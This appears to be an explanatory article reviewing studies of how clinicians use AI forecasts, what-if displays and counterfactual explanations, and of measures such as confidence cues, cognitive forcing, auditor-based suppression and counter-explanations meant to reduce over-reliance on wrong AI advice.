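A what-if display may not improve decisions even if its calculations are accurate, because clinicians may ignore it, misread it or use it to justify a choice they have already made. Few researchers have tested this. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a new method for counterfactual explanations included any test with users. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 studies of the heart in which almost half did not evaluate their AI explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. The existing tests are small, and most recorded people's opinions of a tool rather than the decisions they made with it.

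### The case for and against

Supporters of what-if tools argue that exploring alternatives makes clinicians think about a forecast before they accept it, shows them where the model is fragile, and links the forecast to something they can do next.

Suppose a doctor sees a 40% forecast of sepsis for a patient with a heart rate of 118. She changes the heart rate to 112 and the forecast drops to 15%. She now knows that the forecast depends heavily on one reading, which pain could have raised. She then sees that the result of a missing blood test would move the forecast to either 20% or 60%, so she orders the test. (All figures invented.)

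The same display could also do harm. If the doctor spends a minute on it for each of 30 patients, she loses half an hour. The extra numbers may distract her from the patient. She may prescribe a drug to slow the heart because the forecast is lower at a heart rate of 112, but the drug would not treat an infection. If she already wants to send the patient home, she can keep changing values until the forecast supports that decision.

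### An experiment with stroke therapists

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) is the most direct test of whether what-if information reduces over-reliance. Seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning the trunk.

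Each participant made eight assessments with each of two versions of an AI tool, in random order. One version showed the AI's score and a chart of the three measurements that had influenced it most. The other added written counterfactual explanations, which the researchers generated with DiCE. In one example, the AI's score would fall from a full to a limited range of movement if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow dropped to 0.65 and 0.19. Participants could read these explanations but not try their own changes. With both versions, they recorded their own assessment before seeing the AI's, so judging first doesn't explain the difference between the versions.

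The AI was right in only three of the eight cases with each version because the researchers chose cases to include many errors. In ordinary testing, the same models had F1 scores of 0.93 for range of movement and 0.79 for compensation. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is really the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136. It combines a large fall in how often participants followed wrong advice with a smaller rise in how often they rejected right advice. Each therapist saw wrong advice five times and right advice three times per version, so the counts convert into rates:

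| Change with counterfactual explanations | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice less often | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Rejected right advice more often | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 (9%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

(Rates calculated from the reported counts.)

### Better judgement or general distrust?

With the explanations, therapists became less willing to follow the AI's advice, by almost the same margin whether it was right or wrong. That pattern fits a general drop in trust better than an improved ability to recognise the AI's mistakes. The lay people seem more discerning, since their rejections rose much more for wrong advice than for right. But only seven therapists made the 56 decisions, so one or two people with unusual habits could have changed the therapists' result.

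Distrust paid off in this experiment because the AI was usually wrong. With a better AI, the same behaviour would have a different effect:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fall in following wrong advice − p × rise in rejecting right advice

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right.

| AI right in | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (the experiment) | +9 points | +30 points |
| 60% | −5 points | +14 points |
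| 80% | −17 points | +1 point |
| 90% | −23 points | −6 points |

(Calculated from the rates above.)

By this estimate, counterfactual explanations would make therapists less accurate with any AI that was right more than about 52% of the time. For lay people, the threshold is about 81%. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable tool, because they would see fewer obvious mistakes and might regain trust in it. Still, the calculation shows that nobody can apply the 21% figure to a tool that is right in most cases.

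Participants' trust ratings have the same problem. They rated the version with the chart alone 73.78 out of 100 and the version with counterfactual explanations 45.20. Lee and Chew argue that the lower score is better calibrated because it is closer to the AI's true accuracy of 37.5%. But participants rated how much they could trust the tool, not how often it was right. Anything that lowered their trust would have brought the score closer to 37.5%. If the AI had been right in six of the eight cases (75%), the score of 73.78 would have looked almost perfectly calibrated.

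Participants also found the counterfactual version less useful, more effortful and more frustrating. One therapist thought the text could be confusing. Some of the fall in trust may therefore have come from annoyance with the tool. The researchers would have needed a second set of cases, in which the AI was mostly right, to distinguish better-calibrated trust from general distrust. If trust had stayed low there too, the explanations would have made people more suspicious of the AI without helping them judge when it was right.

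The benefit was much smaller when Lee and Chew compared each group's accuracy before and after it saw the AI's output. When the output was wrong, lay people's F1 score fell by 18.0 points (out of 100) with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactual explanations. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. The four-point difference for lay people is surprisingly small, given that they followed 28 fewer wrong suggestions out of 50 with the explanations. Those counts compare only final answers, so part of the gap in wrong suggestions followed may already have existed in participants' first answers, before they read any explanation.

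Therapists also seem to have been willing to learn from the AI in some cases, rather than distrusting it entirely. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose after they saw its output with counterfactual explanations, although the statistical support for this was weak.

Therapists also took longer with the explanations, averaging 70 seconds per assessment instead of 49. Over 56 decisions, the extra 21 seconds add up to about 20 minutes, for five more right answers. Many clinics would find that worthwhile, but the gain depended on the AI being wrong most of the time. The extra time may itself have caused some of the benefit, because people who spend longer on a case may notice more in the video regardless of what they are reading. A third version with the same amount of text but no counterfactuals would have tested this.

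### Do users learn where the model is weak?

A clinician who understands where a model is fragile should be able to predict its output at least a little better than someone who has seen only its predictions. Röber and colleagues tested this with 236 online workers who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's predictions. The others also saw either a ranking of the most important features, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. A point counterfactual might state that the predicted price would fall by €50,000 if the living area were 92 square metres, while an interval counterfactual would give a range of areas, such as 88 to 96 square metres.

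In the first part, participants saw the AI's predictions for 20 houses and estimated the true prices. Those given interval explanations came closer than those given none, although the differences between the three kinds of explanation could have been due to chance. The second part tested whether participants had learned how the model behaved, by asking them to guess its predictions for another 20 houses. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this.

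In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate each of 30 house prices themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had seen interval explanations chose the AI more often than the group with no explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Choosing the AI more often was sensible because its errors were generally smaller than the participants' own. But participants chose before seeing the AI's prediction for that house, so the result shows that they had more confidence in the AI overall, but not that they could catch a bad prediction.

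The stroke and house-price studies are hard to combine because their tasks and participants were very different. Counterfactual explanations reduced reliance on a bad AI in the stroke study, and interval explanations increased reliance on a fairly good one in the house-price study, which would be expected if these explanations improve judgement. But the house-price study's point counterfactuals, which were closer to those the therapists read, had no significant effect on reliance. Röber and colleagues used a single AI throughout, and they acknowledge that researchers would have to vary its accuracy to learn whether people's trust was justified.

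A display that lets the user change inputs can reveal some faults that fixed explanations hide, such as an unrealistic jump in risk at a threshold. Suppose a model forecasts a 60% risk for patients with a temperature of 38°C or more and 20% for everyone else. A clinician who moves the temperature from 37.9°C to 38°C will see the risk triple and realise that the model can't be right about patients close to the threshold.

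Capitoli, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting clinical diagnosis with interpretable fuzzy probabilistic modelling*, describe an interactive tool for thyroid nodules and kidney disease that avoids such jumps. It lets a patient belong partly to a category. If a temperature of 37.9°C counts as 45% "high fever", the forecast becomes

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 20% = 38%

At 38°C, with a membership of 50%, it would be 40%. (All figures are invented.) This is closer to how a doctor thinks about fever. Capitoli and colleagues compared their method's predictions with those of other models, which can't show whether clinicians make better decisions with the tool.

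A what-if display can also show that a model has the direction of an effect wrong. Most doctors would notice at once if a blood thinner seemed to cause strokes, or if asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia.

Errors in the size of an effect are much harder to notice. In the earlier example with a few errors in recorded severity, the treatment appeared to prevent 1.5 deaths per 100 patients instead of 7.5. A doctor who ticked the treatment box would see a small, plausible benefit and have no reason to doubt it. If the treatment had unpleasant side effects, the doctor might well decide not to use it. Doctors may therefore trust a display more than they should because it passes the obvious checks.

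### From a forecast to a next step

Patients in the anaesthesia studies did better only when the risk forecast came with a recommended treatment, which supports the idea that a tool should recommend an action. SepsisLab does this by recommending laboratory tests. Its developers, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, first interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic sepsis score (*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, 2024). The clinicians considered the score useless or saw it as a competitor, because it predicted the final diagnosis. They needed help earlier, while still working out what might be wrong and which tests to order.

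SepsisLab shows a patient's current risk of sepsis and a near-term forecast of that risk, with an uncertainty range. It also lists the missing lab tests that would help most to narrow that range.

To recommend a test, software has to consider results that nobody has yet. A general way to do this is to draw many plausible values for each missing test, recalculate the forecast for each combination and measure how widely the forecasts spread. The best test is the one whose result would leave the least spread on average. Suppose a patient is missing two results, lactate and the white blood cell count, and all four combinations are equally likely:

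| | White cells normal | White cells raised |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate normal | 15% | 25% |
| Lactate raised | 55% | 65% |

(Forecast risk of sepsis. All figures invented.)

The average forecast is 40%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. After a lactate test, the average would be either 20% or 60%, and the white cell count could then move it by only five points. After a white cell count, the average would be 35% or 45%, and lactate could still move it by 20 points. Statisticians measure the spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

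remaining variance = total variance − variance of the average forecast across the test's possible results

Here the total variance is 425. The lactate test would reduce it to 25 (425 − 400) and the white cell count only to 400 (425 − 25), so the software would recommend the lactate test.

The test that removes the most uncertainty may still not change the doctor's decision. If she would give antibiotics at any risk above 10%, she should treat this patient whatever the lactate result, but if she would treat only above 30%, the result determines whether she should. A tool would need the doctor's threshold to work out whether the test could change her decision. It would also have to account for delay, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, a blood culture takes at least eight hours and a patient with sepsis can die within a few hours of the first symptoms.

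The forecasts for possible test results also depend on which patients had the test in the past. Doctors tend to order lactate tests when they are already worried, so the recorded results may come from sicker patients than this one.

Six clinicians tried a prototype of SepsisLab. They were keen to use it in their daily work and described it as more of a collaborator than a competitor. Zhang and colleagues measured these opinions but not the clinicians' decisions, so the evaluation does not show whether doctors using SepsisLab order better tests, diagnose sepsis sooner or give fewer unnecessary antibiotics.

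Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) compared health coaching plans written with and without simulated futures. They trained a model on data from the wearable devices of about 97,000 people. The model projected how a person's measurements, such as resting heart rate, would change over 12 weeks with more steps, sleep or exercise. The software converted the result into a "health age" and searched for changes in behavior that would lower it without demanding too much effort. A language model then wrote one coaching plan from these projections and another from the person's past data alone.

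Five lifestyle coaches compared the two plans for each of 49 people, without knowing how the software had produced them. They preferred the plan with simulations in 71.4% of 245 comparisons. Five clinicians rated the exercise intensity as safe in 99.2% of reviews of the plans with simulations and 97.6% of reviews of the other plans.

The coaches judged that 73.5% of the simulation-based plans clearly contrasted the benefits of change with carrying on as before, compared with 5.7% of the other plans. This difference is to be expected, because only the simulation-based plans included projections of both futures. Specific projected gains may make a plan more appealing whether or not they are accurate. The clinicians thought some projected gains, four or five years of health age in 12 weeks, were too optimistic. The model learned from people's ordinary behaviour, and people may walk more because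 they already feel well. Its projections therefore have the same weakness as other treatment simulations without randomised data. The researchers did not have patients follow the plans.

### When a scenario looks like a treatment

Interviews with German heart specialists show that clinicians can easily misread what-if information. Haas and colleagues showed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist a prototype that used seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure would soon worsen. Each participant saw one patient's forecast with three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the most influential values, a short rule, and a table of three what-if scenarios. Each scenario listed altered blood values and the risk the model would predict from them.

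Although the interviewers briefly explained how to read each display, six of the 15 participants began by reading the three scenarios as successive measurements of the same patient. The rows described three hypothetical versions of the patient. In an invented example, a doctor who read risks of 60%, 45% and 30% as a sequence would think the patient was recovering and might put off an urgent call. Clearer labels might prevent this mistake, but doctors are used to tables in which rows follow one another in time, and a tool that combines scenarios with a trajectory would make the confusion more likely.

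Clinicians also disagreed about what the scenarios implied for treatment. In one, the forecast risk fell when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, rose. A cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be wrong. The internist pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a substance released into the blood by a strained heart. Another scenario drew an objection because it included a dangerously high sodium level.

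But a cardiologist with 30 years' experience took the table as a guide to treatment: "This shows which therapeutic paths we should pursue to lower the patient's risk." In all, six participants commented favourably on using the scenarios to choose a therapy. The model could not show which therapy would lower a patient's risk, because it had learned which blood values accompany worsening heart failure, not what happens when a doctor changes them. Haas and colleagues describe the scenarios as hypothetical and warn against using them as treatment recommendations.

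These comments show that clinicians look for an action in a what-if display. The strongest argument for what-if tools and the most serious objection to them both concern this behaviour. This helps if the display contains a valid treatment simulation, but if it only recalculates a forecast, the clinician may act on an effect that doesn't exist. The two kinds of display could look identical, so clinicians may read the numbers as treatment effects despite a warning label.

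The interviews also support the complaint about time and overload. Seven of the 15 participants thought the scenario table was too dense or slow to read, and 12 ranked the bar chart first. Eight wanted to combine explanations. One cardiologist suggested showing the bar chart by default and letting clinicians open the scenarios with one click when a patient needed a closer look.

This would save time on routine cases, but it may not reduce over-reliance. Clinicians who are about to accept a wrong forecast usually don't realise that it needs a closer look, so the scenarios would mostly reach those who were already suspicious. Haas and colleagues could not test this because their study used a single patient, asked for opinions, and included no wrong forecast for participants to catch. Twelve participants commented favourably on how the scenarios affected trust, whereas counterfactual explanations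 lowered trust in the stroke experiment.

### Trying scenarios until one agrees

A clinician can use an interactive display to test an opinion or to find support for it. The second is easy to do without noticing. Suppose a doctor wants to discharge a patient but the forecast is slightly too high. There are five values she could reasonably question, and each has a one-in-four chance of bringing the forecast below her threshold if she adjusts it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one adjustment gives her the answer she wants is

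1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

A doctor who chose one value in advance, because she had a reason to doubt it, would have had a 25% chance of finding a scenario that supported the discharge. (All figures are invented.) Both doctors could point to such a scenario, and the patient's record would look the same unless the software had saved the failed attempts.

Some indirect evidence suggests that clinicians use explanations in this way. One therapist in Lee and Chew's study liked the counterfactual explanations because they helped to "confirm any doubt during the assessment". Haas and colleagues cite a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians accepted some parts of an AI's recommendations, set others aside, and found comparisons of alternative treatments especially persuasive. Such selective acceptance could be good clinical reasoning, since the doctor has information about the patient that the software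 lacks, or it could be a way to keep the parts that fit an existing plan. Telling the two apart would require the patient's outcome or an independent judgement of the case.

The experiments with stroke therapists and house prices can't show how often clinicians try scenarios until the forecast agrees with them, because participants read ready-made scenarios. A researcher would have to let clinicians choose their own scenarios, record every attempt and check whether they stopped as soon as the forecast agreed. The software could also ask for a reason before each recalculation, which would slow aimless searching but add to the time clinicians already complain about.

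### What researchers have measured

In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues compared counterfactual (what-if) explanations with three other kinds and with no explanation. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, medical professionals used a realistic mock-up to confirm or reject prescriptions, with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong, and reported how much they trusted the AI. The professionals found two of the four kinds easier to understand than the others. Naiseh and colleagues concluded that explanations in general can introduce over-reliance, and this gives no reason to think what-if explanations are an exception.

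The other study concerns PHORA, an interactive dashboard for pulmonary arterial hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). PHORA plots a patient's clinical data over time along with an estimate of survival risk. Mathur, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *PAH Patient Perspectives on AI Survival Assessments*, used it in interviews with eight patients, eight support group leaders and two caregivers to learn how they interpreted such estimates and might use them when discussing treatment. Doctors may well view such a dashboard with the patient, so a misleading scenario could influence both of them.

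| Study | Participants | What they used | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 clinicians | SepsisLab prototype | Opinions |
| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart professionals | Ready-made scenarios | Opinions and some misreadings |
| Mathur and colleagues | 18 patients, group leaders and caregivers | Interactive dashboard | Opinions |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 coaches, 5 clinicians | Plans based on simulations | Preferences and ratings of safety |
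| Naiseh and colleagues | Medical professionals | Ready-made explanations | Self-reported trust |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 online workers | Ready-made explanations | Accuracy and reliance, outside medicine |
| Lee and Chew | 7 therapists, 10 lay people | Ready-made explanations | Accuracy, reliance and trust |

None of these studies measured what happened to patients. Only one measured clinicians' accuracy, and it included seven clinicians. The evidence on trajectory displays is stronger because hospitals have tested some of them in randomised trials. The heart-rate monitor for premature babies reduced deaths, while CoMET did not improve outcomes in adults with heart disease. Those displays showed how risk was changing but did not let staff try out alternatives, so the trials didn't test whether a what-if function adds any benefit. Some of the German cardiologists asked for trajectories,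 and one said that a steep rise in a blood value matters more than any single reading.

None of the seven studies randomly assigned clinicians to either an interactive what-if display or an ordinary forecast. A useful trial would have three groups. One would see only the forecast, a second could also explore scenarios, and a third would see the forecast and spend as much extra time reconsidering the case as the second group spent exploring scenarios. Every clinician would give an answer before seeing the forecast. If the what-if group rejected more wrong forecasts than the group with extra time, and accepted just as many right ones, the display would have improved judgement.

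Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose clinicians normally follow wrong advice half the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. Each group would need about 170 decisions with wrong advice. If the AI erred in 10% of cases, as a good product might, each group would need about 1,700 cases in total, and more if each clinician judged many of them. Researchers need far fewer cases if they include more errors, as Lee and Chew did, but participants then have good reason to distrust the AI.

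## What other measures reduce over-reliance?

Hospitals have simpler options than what-if tools. They can warn clinicians that a piece of advice may be wrong, make them pause, hide doubtful advice or change what the AI writes. Researchers have tested several of these measures with more clinicians than the stroke experiment's seven therapists, though mostly on written cases.

### A warning light beside the advice

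*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning displayed next to a language model's recommendation. The researchers gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physician could consult or ignore. They had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

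Physicians randomly assigned to one group saw two additional cues. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, listed under the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light's colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 40% would average 70% and turn the light red.

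Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered the whole diagnostic process, but the final diagnosis counted most. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that tracks trials, the most accurate diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one nine, while each correct supporting or opposing finding earned one. The gain could therefore have come from a minority of physicians who changed a wrong diagnosis, even if the others reasoned much as they would have without the cues.

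The cues could have worked by giving physicians information about each case or by making them more careful in general. General caution would also lead them to reject some right advice. The abstract reports a single difference between the groups and doesn't say whether this happened. If the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, very different effects could lie behind them:

| Possible effect of the cues | Score when advice is wrong | Score when advice is right | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average if 10% of advice is wrong |
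|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians catch more errors | +15 | 0 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Physicians distrust all advice more | +20 | −5 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Physicians judge both kinds of advice better | +10 | +5 | +7.5 | +5.5 |

(Percentage points. All figures invented to match the trial's average.)

A hospital would want the third effect, but the second might harm it. The registered main aim was to improve scores on cases with flawed advice. If the 7.6 points refer only to those cases, they don't measure performance on cases where the advice was correct.

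The design also can't show whether any effect came from the information in the cues or from added caution, because one group saw both cues and the other saw neither. Two more groups would help, one shown only ChatGPT's usual accuracy and the other shown an orange light on every recommendation. If the constant orange light worked as well as the light based on the three models' ratings, those ratings would have added nothing.

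The ratings probably carried some information, since another language model may well detect an error that a person has inserted into an otherwise sound answer. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own could be harder to detect. GPT-5.1, which supplied one of the three ratings, may fail to detect them, and the other two models may miss some of the same errors.

The light takes clinicians little time to use, though the hospital has to run three more models for every recommendation. The main danger is a green light on a wrong answer, which could leave a physician less careful than they would be without the light. Clinicians could also learn to dismiss a light that is nearly always orange, as nurses did with sepsis alerts.

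### Training alone

All the physicians in the nudge trial had completed at least ten hours of training on language models, so the cues added to any benefit from the training. In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, flawed advice lowered their scores despite 20 hours of training.

Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison. To measure the effect of training, researchers could offer the course to a random half of a group of physicians, test everyone with a mixture of right and wrong advice, and then offer the course to the rest. The result matters because training takes 10 to 20 hours for each clinician, and possibly more when the software changes.

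### Making the clinician stop and think

Asking for the clinician's own answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. A program can also impose a pause or hide its advice until the user asks for it. Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor stops to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it.

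In the best-known experiment with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation among 199 people recruited online. Forcing reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing may therefore do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

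*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested milder prompts with 108 people who each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of additional support. In the first two steps, they distinguished poorly between good and bad suggestions. When they had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time (94 of 203). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 42% of the time (200 of 481).

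Showing participants the AI's confidence alongside their own significantly improved accuracy. Reflective questions written by the AI did not, and neither did only asking participants how confident they were. Only 18 people tried each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions. The result still suggests that people need something to check the advice against, and that asking them to think harder may not be enough.

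Another approach is to explain only part of a solution and let the user work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting spelling and grammar. It reports that people followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but that full explanations worked better still. In tasks like these, a full explanation is easy to check, as the highlighted route was in the maze experiment, so hiding part of it removes useful evidence.

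Forcing also takes time. In an invented example, a clinician receives 100 recommendations a day, five of them wrong, and a ten-second pause on each recommendation lowers the share of wrong ones the clinician follows from 50% to 40%. The pauses take about 17 minutes a day and prevent one error every two days, which is about 33 minutes of waiting per prevented error. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers, but not if they are trivial. Clinicians who dislike the pauses may also spend them looking at something else.

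### Hiding advice that is probably wrong

A hospital could hide doubtful AI advice rather than rely on clinicians to catch it. In this approach, called suppression, a second model learns from the first model's past mistakes to predict when it is likely to be wrong or uncertain, and hides the first model's advice in those cases. Clinicians then decide without the AI's advice, so a hidden error can't anchor their judgment.

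The auditor will also hide some right advice. Whether suppression helps depends on this balance:

gain = share of cases with wrong advice hidden × (unaided accuracy − w) − share with right advice hidden × (r − unaided accuracy)

As before, r and w are the clinician's accuracy with right and wrong advice. The invented clinician from earlier is right in 75% of cases alone, 90% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice, so hiding wrong advice raises accuracy on those cases by 30 points, and hiding right advice lowers it by 15. Suppose the auditor hides 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. If the AI is right in 60% of cases, the clinician's accuracy rises from 72% to 78.3%. If the AI is right in 90%, accuracy rises only from 85.5% to about 86%, because there is less wrong advice to hide and more right advice that could be hidden by mistake.

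In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested suppression on emergency department records from two American hospitals, Vanderbilt in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. In the triage task, the AI predicted whether a new patient would die or go to intensive care within a day. In the discharge task, it predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how those clinicians would have responded to the AI.

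| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with all advice | Clinicians with some advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 77.2% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 77.3–78.4% |
| Triage, Boston | 80.4% | 88.1% | 83.7% | 80.6–81.1% |
| Discharge, Nashville | 90.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.5–91.4% |
| Discharge, Boston | 92.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 88.5–91.7% |

(How often a patient who had the outcome ranked above one who did not; chance would give 50%. The ranges cover three auditors.)

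Suppression worked better than showing all the advice in the discharge task, where clinicians were better than the AI, but it lost most of the AI's benefit in triage, where the AI was better. Nashville discharges were the only case in which clinicians with suppression did better than both clinicians alone and clinicians who saw all the advice. With one of the three auditors there, the result was 90.5%, the same as for clinicians alone, probably because that auditor hid nearly all the advice that would have changed a decision. In Boston, clinicians would have done better without the AI at all.

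These results depend heavily on how the simulated clinicians behaved. They always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took at least five medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients they accepted 20% of warnings. They never accepted advice that a patient was less ill than they had thought. Brown and colleagues based these rules on earlier research into alerts, and the findings held when they varied the 20% acceptance rate. But false reassurance could not mislead a simulated clinician, so the study can't show whether suppression would prevent doctors from sending sick patients home because of wrong AI advice.

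Real clinicians would also notice that advice is sometimes missing. They might ignore a tool that works intermittently, or assume that any advice they see is sound. Brown and colleagues warn that the second reaction could strengthen automation bias, especially if the auditor becomes less accurate as the hospital's patients change. An auditor could also withhold useful advice for some groups of patients if the first model performs worse for them, although suppression did not generally make the simulated decisions less fair.

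A traffic light and an auditor both need a way to detect errors in the AI's advice. The traffic light leaves doubtful advice on the screen, so clinicians can overrule the warning, but the advice can still influence them. If the auditor suppresses the advice instead, it can't influence clinicians, but they also can't choose to follow it.

### Arguments against the AI's own answer

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the AI's answer may be wrong. For instance, the AI might suggest bronchitis but add that a high fever would also fit pneumonia.

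*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested counter-explanations with doctors recruited online, 20 in each version of the experiment. Each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with one of four conditions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

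Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their subsequent mistakes well. When doctors had first given a different answer, they switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected correct diagnoses 68% of the time when trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed counter-explanations only when trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% and accuracy rose by 8% to 20% across the doctors' task and two versions of a science quiz for lay people.

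Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less, and in one version of the quiz, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading them closely when they appear on every case. The researchers also showed doctors and lay people with low trust reasons in favour of the AI's answer, and these participants then rejected correct advice less often.

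As with the traffic light, some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from the interruption. In the science quiz, a ten-second pause with no new information also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. GPT-4o had written counter-explanations for both right and wrong answers, so the doctor could not tell from seeing one whether the AI had erred, and had to judge whether the objection was good.

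This measure would be hard to use in a hospital. The software intervened based on trust ratings that doctors gave after every case, soon after learning the right answer. In practice, clinicians may not learn the answer for months. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people used the system, but the estimates were too inaccurate to identify moments of high or low trust. A hospital would have to keep asking its staff how much they trusted the software, or show counter-explanations every time and accept the smaller benefit.

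### Weighing evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The clinician names the possibilities they are considering, and the software sets out the evidence for and against each one without recommending an answer.

For the woman with palpitations, the irregular rhythm would support both atrial fibrillation and extra beats, and the P waves would be evidence against atrial fibrillation. The doctor would have no printed diagnosis to agree with. However, a doctor who thought only of atrial fibrillation might never ask about extra beats. If the software suggested possible diagnoses to prevent this, the ones it chose and the order it listed them in could act as a recommendation.

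The evidence for this approach is indirect. In the simulated emergencies described earlier, participants did somewhat better with an AI summary that made no recommendations than with no AI, at least when they answered late. But a summary doesn't weigh the evidence for competing diagnoses.

*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a 2026 study, reports that radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it presented a differential diagnosis, the list of possible causes that doctors routinely draw up. They performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. The study didn't test Miller's proposal, because the model was still making suggestions. But it does show that offering several diagnoses instead of one need not make clinicians more critical, since a list looks thorough and a radiologist may not ask what is missing from it.

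Using evaluative AI would also be more work for clinicians than accepting a recommendation with a click. The extra work may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis but not for the hundredth routine X-ray of the day.

### Reminding clinicians who is responsible

People may check advice less carefully if they feel someone else shares the blame for a mistake. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) is a randomised trial that tested whether statements about responsibility changed physicians' decisions. The main analysis included 96 Chinese physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each diagnosed ten written cases, half easy and half difficult, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, physicians could revise their own.

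One group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared that responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statements about responsibility.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
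| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician. Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Telling them they were equally responsible may have lowered accuracy, but this could be due to chance.

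Physicians in the dynamic and equal groups changed their diagnoses at about the same rate, and more often than those in the other two groups. Since the dynamic group was much more accurate than the equal group, its physicians probably chose better when to change. That is more encouraging than the results for the stroke therapists, whose rejections rose almost equally for right and wrong advice. But Liu and Wu don't report separate results for right and wrong AI diagnoses, which would show directly whether the reminders reduced over-reliance, under-reliance or both.

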